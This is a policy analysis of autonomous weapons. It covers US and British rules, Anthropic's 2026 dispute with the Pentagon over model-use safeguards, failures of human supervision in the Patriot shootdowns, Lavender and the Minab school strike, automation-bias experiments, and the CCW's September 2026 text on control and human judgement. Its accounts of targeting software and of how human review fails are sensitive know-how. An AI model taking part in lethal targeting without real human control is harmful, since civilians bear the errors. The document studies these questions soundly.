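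The main exemption from the senior review for autonomous weapons covers supervised defences that attack only objects, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected are also exempt. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but "any tank of this model" does not count. A munition that searches for any radar of a certain type is therefore autonomous under the directive and would need approval. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons that attack people, but they would also need approval.

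American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review process in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch also criticised the directive for not applying to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, with the reasons and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

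These rules may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not say which safeguards count as unnecessary. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a hurried rewrite would weaken testing (Gallego (2026)). He added that an adversary could deliberately provoke a friendly-fire or civilian incident with a poorly tested weapon to make allies close their bases to American forces.

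The Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into law and create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. A register would help correct estimates like q once a weapon is in service and testers no longer choose the conditions. The Senate draft would also require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

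The Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. Reviewers and testers will have to work faster to examine each system as closely as the directive intends.

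Britain's policy is more general. Its 2022 statement on AI in defence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Users may provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. British officers can therefore adapt control to the weapon and the setting, as Boulanin and colleagues recommend, but the policy sets no maximum search area or duration. Neither country has a general rule that would prohibit the two-hour search in the worked example but allow the half-hour one.

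### Can the companies that supply the AI set limits?

Developers of general-purpose AI models can restrict how customers use them, and in 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to hold the Pentagon to such restrictions. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

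The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into presidential policy. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of, disable, or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

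There is a good case for part of this. A supplier that switched off a system in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers and civilians, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. But a refusal to supply a model for a particular purpose does not create this danger if it is agreed before anyone depends on the model. The memorandum's broad wording puts pressure on companies that want to limit use in advance as well as those that might want a remote off switch.

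Even without that pressure, a developer's terms would be a narrow safeguard. They apply only to that company's products, and the memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several suppliers, so the Pentagon could turn to a competitor with looser terms. Many autonomous weapons, including munitions that home in on radar signals, don't need a general-purpose AI model. A company may also have little ability to find out how a military customer uses its model on a classified network.

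Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can at least force a public argument about a use it objects to. If the Pentagon gets its "any lawful use" terms from every supplier, the only limits left will be the law and the Pentagon's own policies. Neither currently prohibits all fully autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic's safeguards would have kept its models out of them.

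## Do people who supervise weapons really control them?

Anthropic's safeguards would have kept a person involved in decisions to attack. Many proposed rules have the same aim, but a supervisor protects civilians only by noticing when the machine is wrong and intervening. The best-documented failures of supervision come from air defence, where soldiers have supervised automated weapons for decades and investigators have reconstructed what the crews saw and did.

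### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. The battery also queried the jet's identification transponder and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

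A human therefore approved this attack. The British board of inquiry listed what had shaped the decision:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace.
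- The battery had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew did not know.
- Patriot crews learned in training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but got little practice in spotting false alarms.

The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. The crew had the power and the time to prevent the deaths, but almost everything they could see suggested they should fire. American investigators also concluded that the crew had followed procedure, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

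Accounts differ on how automatic the firing was. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the 2003 shootdowns were "believed" to have happened in a mode that needs no crew input. The British account, in which the crew launched the missile, is better evidence because the board had witness statements from American personnel.

Two days later a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16, according to SpaceNews. The following week a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven Patriot engagements by American units during the war. Nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit allied aircraft. The two aircraft account for 18 per cent of the engagements, though eleven engagements are too few for a reliable error rate.

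The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", MIT Technology Review reported. The board thought such a design would be needed against heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles and many coalition aircraft were flying, so a system set up to react quickly had many more chances to hit friendly aircraft than enemy missiles.

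Hawley's study began when Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, became worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry files, interviewed staff and watched crews train. They traced the problem to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. Engineers had automated tasks without working out what the operators would still have to do or whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training didn't cover this and consisted largely of "rote drills". The army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had in one sense done what the army trained them to do.

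### Air defence beyond Patriot

Supervised air defences are common. The campaign group Drone Wars UK cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which the group published with the University of Southern Denmark, examines automation in 28 such systems and several notorious failures, including Iran's destruction of a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. In a summary of the study, Bode argues that decades of developing and using these systems have gradually reduced meaningful human control in specific situations, and that this sets a bad precedent. Air defences may therefore be poor evidence for governments that cite them as proof that supervision works, since their use may have weakened it.

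This is a strong argument against treating existing practice as the standard. It is weaker evidence of how often supervision fails, because investigators examine accidents but usually not correct decisions to hold fire.

People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Telling operators to be more sceptical of machines might have helped the Patriot crew, who trusted a system that was wrong, but it would not have prevented this disaster.

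### How much time does a supervisor have?

A missile flying at 700 metres per second reaches a ship about 21 seconds after radar detects it 15 kilometres away. The person supervising the ship's defences gets only part of that time. Suppose the crew must destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. The missile gets that close after 18.6 seconds, and if the interceptor takes 2 seconds to fly that far, the crew must fire within 16.6 seconds of detection. If the computer needs the first 4 seconds to track and classify the missile, the supervisor has 12.6 seconds to notice the alert, judge it and act.

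If four missiles arrive together, one person judging each separately has about 3 seconds per missile. If the radar first detects a missile at 5 kilometres, the last moment to fire comes 2.3 seconds later, before the computer has finished classifying it. No one can approve the shot in that case, so the crew can decide only whether to turn on automatic mode.

More time to decide helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something new. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had a minute, nearly five times the 12.6 seconds in this example, but they had no independent way to check the computer's output.

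### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on it with people in military training. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, judged whether pictures of aircraft showed their own side's planes or an enemy's. They had up to ten seconds per picture and could use three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After each answer, most cadets got advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" or as still in testing.

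In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 civilians of similar age and education. These figures understate the problem because they include many trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

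They also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They call this algorithm aversion, the rejection of good machine advice. The figures are probably much too high. Only about half of the advice was correct, so if cadets had rejected correct advice in 229 of 516 trials, they would have turned down almost nine in ten correct suggestions. More likely, the count includes many trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

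The civilians came from an earlier experiment with the same task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. They were most likely to change their answers when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave operators more prone to automation bias than no course.

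The West Point result is encouraging, but it does not show that training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, did better than the civilians in practice rounds, and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They were also students filling in a short survey, so the result may not hold for tired officers with a commander waiting for an answer.

The task was also easier than real supervision because participants committed to their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first. And the experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not warned them.

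More accurate machines may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has seen a thousand correct classifications has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jammers near the target can cut a small attack drone's radio link during the final approach, and hills or buildings may block the signal as the drone descends. Developers have responded with software that locks onto the target and finishes the attack without the pilot. If the link fails 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can call off the attack during the last 20 seconds.

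Armies have fielded this kind of guidance. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in the CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that the guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Of the nearly two million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, about 10,000 were AI-enhanced. In June 2025 Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither Ukraine nor Russia had yet deployed AI drones at scale.

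Software that finds targets on its own has done less well. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, but it gives a practical reason to let a pilot choose the target.

The evidence from Ukraine therefore concerns people's ability to call off a strike at the last moment more than their choice of target. Pilots can keep that ability despite jamming if they use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Both armies fly such drones, although the cable limits their range and can snag. A rule requiring that pilots be able to turn a drone away until impact would force armies to use such links or give up many locked-on drones.

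### Lavender and the officers who approve targets

Decision-support software leaves the attack to people, which is one reason the CCW's draft text on autonomous weapons does not cover it. But a person who approves a target the software proposes can have as little control as the supervisor of an automatic gun. The best-known allegation that this has happened concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used in Gaza.

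In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* published an investigation based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

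The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both sides accept that analysts use Lavender, but they disagree about what it does and how carefully people check the results. Kahn and colleagues consider the reports of approvals within seconds "likely incorrect", citing a later *Washington Post* investigation. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They discuss this only in a footnote, so the question remains open.

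If they are right, the decisive human judgement was the choice of a confidence level. A commander who lowers it adds thousands of names to the list, including those of more innocent people, and the officer who reviews each name can catch these errors only with separate evidence. If the *+972* account is right, officers could not catch them at all, because they checked only that the target was a man, and taking longer over that check would not have shown whether he was the wrong man.

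### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (Associated Press, 2026). *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers, while Iranian state media have put the toll at 168.

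In September a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command had told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*.

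Without those findings, explanations of the error rest mainly on unnamed sources. An official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that it may have relied on outdated data. The military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to a report in Egypt Independent. In July three sources told CNN that officers had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts about it (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

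The part AI played is unresolved. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon had relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support program, to identify priority targets in the campaign. That does not show that Maven proposed the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI or other data-processing software was to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

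Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who say the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They say analysts missed both public information about the school and satellite images of new walls and a separate entrance. Albergotti argues that AI might have caught the mistake. By November, however, *Newsweek* cited press reports that blamed over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to *The Next Web*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

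Even if AI had no part in choosing the school, the case is evidence against treating human approval as proof of control. According to Albergotti, people would normally have reviewed the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But reviewers who work from the same old file as the original analyst may repeat the analyst's mistake. And if CNN's sources are right, people chose to ignore a valid warning from the software, which is the opposite of automation bias.

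### Can training and better design restore control?

Many engineers and officers would reply that these are failures of training, displays and staffing, which armies can fix. The inquiries into the Patriot shootings partly support this view. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley recommended redesigning operators' roles so that soldiers made the final decision, and the army developed new software to address many of the deficiencies. But Hawley's 2007 report came too early to show whether the changes reduced mistaken shots in combat.

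Some of the best remedies for the Tornado case had little to do with supervision. The British reviewers called for a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. A working transponder would have stopped the computer from classifying the jet as a missile, so the Patriot crew would not have had to catch the mistake.

Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best screens and procedures make users think critically and verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It may also help to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. Operators have time to do this when reviewing a list of buildings, but not when a missile is 21 seconds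 away.

Workload limits are easier to calculate than to accept, because a minimum review time would give up some of the speed that makes targeting software attractive to armies. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to *Newsweek*. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, one American corps used Maven with twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The number of people who reviewed the Iranian targets is not public, but twenty people working twelve-hour shifts would have about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, or 7 if two people checked each one. That may be enough time to compare a new satellite image with an old one and search the internet for a school, but not to investigate a doubtful result.

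An article in War on the Rocks goes further, arguing that human control is sometimes impossible, or an illusion that distracts from other ways to make AI safe. Its example is a ship's self-defence system, which may work better with no human in the loop. The short time available for decisions supports the argument for that kind of weapon. It doesn't support removing people from decisions about attacking buildings, which rarely have to be made in seconds, so the remedies deserve a proper trial in those cases.

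### What a person's presence proves

A supervisor's presence shows that someone could have intervened, and perhaps whom to question afterwards. An inspector would need to know whether the supervisor had time to decide, information from a source other than the machine, and permission to refuse without punishment before treating that presence as evidence of control. The Patriot crew had time but lacked independent information. A ship's crew may lack time and still have the kind of control the ICRC describes if they turn the gun on only where nothing but a missile could trigger it.

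Records of what supervisors decide would be better evidence of control than their presence. If 5 of every 100 targets that a program proposes are wrong and supervisors reject 1 of every 100, they catch at most one error in five. A high rejection rate would not prove that they catch most errors, because they might be rejecting valid targets.

Armies could measure how much control human reviewers have by adding known false targets to exercises and counting how many the reviewers stop, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Neither the United States nor Israel appears to have published such figures for Maven or Lavender, so outsiders have little basis for judging how much control the reviewers of those systems have.

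## What did states agree about human control in September 2026?

The CCW's expert group adopted a text on autonomous weapons on the night of 4 September 2026. The text covers only weapons that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention, which excludes targeting software such as Maven because a person approves the targets it proposes. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the convention's 128 parties had agreed on a set of basic elements for the weapons covered. One element is that complying with the law requires "control and human judgment". Governments could accept that phrase while disagreeing about what a person must still be able to do once the weapon is in flight. The chair also removed several more specific clauses to get their agreement.

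The natural text for comparison is GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December 2025, which had the group's provisional consensus. The chair, In den Bosch, revised it in June 2026 and put it into a draft final report in July. In August he circulated "additional suggestions", which delegates debated at the start of the final week. This account comes from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-generated transcripts. They are better evidence of what governments wanted than of the final wording, because delegates settled much of the text in informal evening meetings. Paragraph numbers also changed. The list of control measures was in paragraph 36 in July, 38 in August, 37 on 3 September and 36 again by the following evening.

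### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The adopted version, paragraph 25 of the report, refers instead to components "operating together", and the combination must be able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The adopted text appears in the legal scholar Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

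If an operator approves each target, however quickly, the operator has intervened and the text does not apply. The text also appears to leave out weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 4 September that this means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon identifies which objects belong to it, the text covers the weapon. The American directive makes almost the same distinction between a chosen formation of tanks and any tank of a given model.

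The new elements on control and testing therefore cover a munition that searches a district for radars. They do not cover a drone that a pilot locked on to one tank before jamming cut the link, or a salvo of missiles fired at a particular column of tanks, even if the column has driven into a village by the time the missiles arrive. The ordinary law of war still applies in both cases.

The reference to loss of life in the adopted wording could have created a larger exemption, by letting a government argue that a weapon built to hit equipment is not lethal. Under the December draft, a weapon used only to destroy objects or cause injury still counted as a lethal autonomous weapon. The chair tried to prevent the exemption by recording that "is capable of" applies to the whole description, and that neither the weapon's intended purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered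 but not adopted proposals based on purpose and function. On the chair's reading, a ship's gun built to shoot down missiles is covered, since it could also kill an aircraft's crew.

Sari thinks the adopted paragraph may cover too much. Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to function. A weather station that supplied data to a missile battery did not count, because the battery could fire without it. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, processors and launchers, one sensor might find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which combination is the weapon. A sensor might then need a legal review as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack. Sari doubts the chair's statement to delegates that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning".

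The looser phrase helps with an earlier complaint. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers objected in January when the chair put "identify" back into the description. They feared it would narrow the scope, presumably because an army could use one system to identify objects and another to attack them, then claim that neither did everything on the list. The army could not argue this if the two systems counted as a combination operating together.

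### Why the words changed places

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. By July 2026 the chair had dropped "context-appropriate", and the August suggestions gave context a paragraph of its own. They also reordered the remaining words as "control and human judgment", so "human", which could describe both nouns in the December draft, now describes only "judgment". A new sentence allowed human beings to exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use would comply with international humanitarian law.

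Israel had objected to the old order in earlier discussions. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, its delegate argued that treating "human judgment and control" as one concept strongly encourages people to read it as continuing human control over a weapon in operation. Israel thinks people can also exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan a mission or activate the weapon.

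The British delegate argued that armed forces control both their people and their equipment, and called human mechanisms "only one facet" of the controls that legal compliance may require. Britain held that a person must make the legal judgement about an attack's expected effects and that measures of control then put that judgement into practice, and it wanted the paragraph to state this link. Japan backed the British proposal and thought reversing the two terms made both clearer. But Japan also agreed with the African group that judgement comes before control, a point Pakistan used to argue for the old order.

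Norway called the reversal "already a major concession" and wanted to keep the emphasis on human control. It argued that the text should protect the human role because machines are taking over tasks that people used to perform. It also said that people must interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and must be able to apply the results to the weapon by directing and limiting what it does. Pakistan objected that "human" now described only the judgement, so the text could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Its delegate said that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things."

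Other delegates' remarks that afternoon gave Pakistan's worry some basis. Besides the British comment about human mechanisms, Finland argued that a weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort an attack at any point. Software that calls off a strike when it detects a bus would be useful, but if it counts as "control", a government could claim to have met half the requirement without a person doing anything. The sentence about human beings exercising control partly addresses this problem, which is why Greece accepted the reversal.

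Israel's objection to the old order is less convincing, because the July draft already made clear that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct human control. Norway pointed this out and would have preferred to keep that text. China also asked for the old order and wanted human control to be the core of the paragraph, so the dispute was not simply between military powers and everyone else.

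The reversal was still in place a week later, when the chair presented the adopted report to the preparatory committee. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the requirement was for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That wording was an American compromise, close to the convention's preamble. Israel had wanted to mention only international humanitarian law, while Bangladesh and Pakistan wanted a broader reference that would include, for example, the rules on state responsibility. Norway thought the American wording meant much the same as the broader one.

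### Is a decision before launch enough?

Few governments objected to indirect control, meaning control through limits that people set beforehand. Canada said that a person might act before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, as long as people control its effects. Bangladesh and Nigeria accepted the phrase but did not want it to excuse involvement that was merely "procedural" or "nominal".

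The condition "provided they determine" was more contentious. An officer might study a district, conclude in good faith that every likely strike there would be lawful, and launch a munition that will search it for hours. Refugees might then camp beside radars in the district. Pakistan argued, according to the United Nations transcript, that the officer would have satisfied the proposed paragraph at launch, whether or not anyone could still stop the weapon. Norway said a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires constant care, so people must reassess an attack when circumstances change.

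Israel objected that the same condition demanded too much. Its delegate feared that it would require a person to make a determination for each use of the weapon. In Israel's view, the law does not require this, and such a requirement would contradict the idea of indirect control. Israel proposed requiring only that the use of the weapon comply with the law, without prescribing how anyone decides that it will. Ukraine defended the condition, comparing a judgement based on anticipated effects to the "reasonable military commander" standard that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed.

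Ireland proposed replacing the condition with a duty that would continue after launch. Under its wording, as other delegates quoted it, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, but they would have to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Panama, Colombia and Pakistan supported the proposal, and Denmark called it promising.

Singapore replied that the Irish wording implied constant human control and contradicted the notion of autonomy. When an air defence system faces threats that arrive within seconds, a person is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and wanted to delete "throughout the operation of the system".

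Norway read Ireland's wording to mean that whenever the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon. It did not think the wording required continuous control. Norway proposed an amended version that required the ability to apply such judgements "where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

Singapore's example is not a serious problem under Norway's reading. The crew of a ship's gun cannot judge each incoming missile, but they can decide when to turn on automatic mode and switch it off if a civilian aircraft strays into the area. The duty would matter much more for the munition that searches for radars. An army would need a dependable way to recall it, a flight short enough that little could change, or a sensor that could detect relevant changes. Each of these has a military drawback. Finland's deletion would have kept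 the duty but left governments to argue about when it applied.

Pakistan thought the two sides were closer than they seemed. The United States had also proposed that people should give effect to their judgements, including through measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan saw the remaining difference as one between requiring care and requiring the ability to control the weapon. A commander can act carefully and still have no means of stopping a weapon, so a duty of care alone would not guarantee control.

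The chair's suggested paragraph also referred only to "human beings" and didn't specify whose judgement counts. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which attended as observers, proposed naming "those who plan or decide upon an attack", the phrase in Article 57. They wanted those people to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects in the circumstances at the time. Their wording would have brought the text closer to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, under which at least one identifiable person must understand the weapon.

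On 3 September the chair circulated a redraft based on an informal discussion the previous evening. The chair said that many delegations could accept the paragraph but some still had concerns, so informal talks continued. When presenting the adopted report, the chair said that it specified how people exercise control and human judgement. In that presentation, the chair did not mention a capacity to act on a judgement after launch.

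### What became of the specific limits

The December draft backed its general phrase with a list of measures and several duties for states. Some of these disappeared or became weaker during 2026, and a few became stronger.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Latest position in the 2026 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Components "functionally integrated"; use need not be lethal | Components "operating together" and capable of causing loss of life |
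| Human role | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgement |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Ban still in the July draft; not among the main changes the chair announced on 3 September |
| Making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain", with exceptions | Chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
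| Number of engagements | One of the listed limits | Not in the text debated on 1 September |
| Types of target | Use only against "military objects" | Restriction gone by July |
| Changes the weapon makes to its mission | No "significant" change without human intervention | No "material" change unless a person makes or authorises it |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard, as part of the chain of command | Apparently kept on 3 September, in a separate item |
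| Legal reviews | States "should" conduct them | States "must", each according to its own obligations |
| Predictability and explainability | No express requirement | In the July draft; chair added clarifications on 3 September |
| Bias | States "should" prevent and mitigate it | Safeguards still in the text on 3 September |

The clearest deletion was a paragraph in the December draft saying that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can never be used lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty. "Should" would have weakened existing obligations, so the chair removed the paragraph and left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this.

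Campaigners also criticized the paragraph, because it let states keep small numbers of such weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, an exception that the chair had taken from the treaty banning cluster munitions. Acheson reports that observers called this a loophole in January, and that one of them wanted to delete the whole paragraph. Removing the paragraph ended the exception, but the remaining prohibitions in the December draft concerned the use of weapons, so a government could build a stockpile without breaching any of them.

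More delegations defended the deleted reference to the number of engagements. On 1 September, Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked the chair to restore it, and the ICRC noted that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had done the same. Norway accepted that the broader term "scale of operation" already included it. But a maximum number of attacks before someone must authorise more gives an officer practical guidance that "scale" does not. Denmark welcomed the deletion. China wanted to remove scale, duration and geographical scope as well, leaving only the types of target, arguing that different battles call for different approaches.

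On 3 September the chair described what seems to be the same item as "in essence" the language of the group's 2023 report. That report covered targets, duration and scope but set no limit on the number of engagements, so the limit was probably still left out. Its omission matters more than its overlap with "scale" suggests, because the limit would guard against badly wrong estimates of a weapon's error rate.

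In August, the ICRC asked states to restore the rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and it cited the December draft as an earlier version that contained this rule. But the December draft limited the weapons only to "military objects". A government could have argued that a bridge becomes a military object while troops are crossing it, whereas the ICRC's category excludes bridges. Restoring the December wording would therefore not by itself have given the ICRC the rule it wanted. The changes that the chair presented on 3 September did not include the restriction on targets.

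States kept the rule against weapons changing their own missions, but its wording leaves room for interpretation. The chair considered terms such as "substantially" ambiguous and replaced them with "material". Israel had wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law, arguing that a system could lawfully update itself within limits that people had set in advance. Türkiye later recorded a similar understanding that the weapon may carry out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised.

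The December draft's measure on the responsible chain of command also mentioned ethical considerations and a human assessment of legal obligations. Israel found the combination confusing and wanted to keep only the opening sentence, on the chain of command. China proposed a similar cut. On 3 September the chair moved the chain of command into its own item but kept the rest as another item, because many delegations considered it essential.

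The wording on legal reviews became stronger on paper. In December, reviews were among several things that states "should" do, and observers had complained to the chair that reviews, testing and training ought to be obligations. By the evening of 4 September, the paragraph on reviews used "must", but the chair had also amended it to reflect states' different obligations. A state that has not joined Additional Protocol I can therefore say that it is required to do less than one that has.

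The December draft also called for a new review when modifications had a "significant impact" on how a weapon finds and attacks targets or on its anticipated effects. When delegates discussed reviews on 2 September, Mexico shared the concerns of Belgium and others about the word "substantial", according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026). The chair chose "material" throughout the text, which is consistent but sets no measurable threshold, so an army that updates its recognition software every week must still decide which updates are material.

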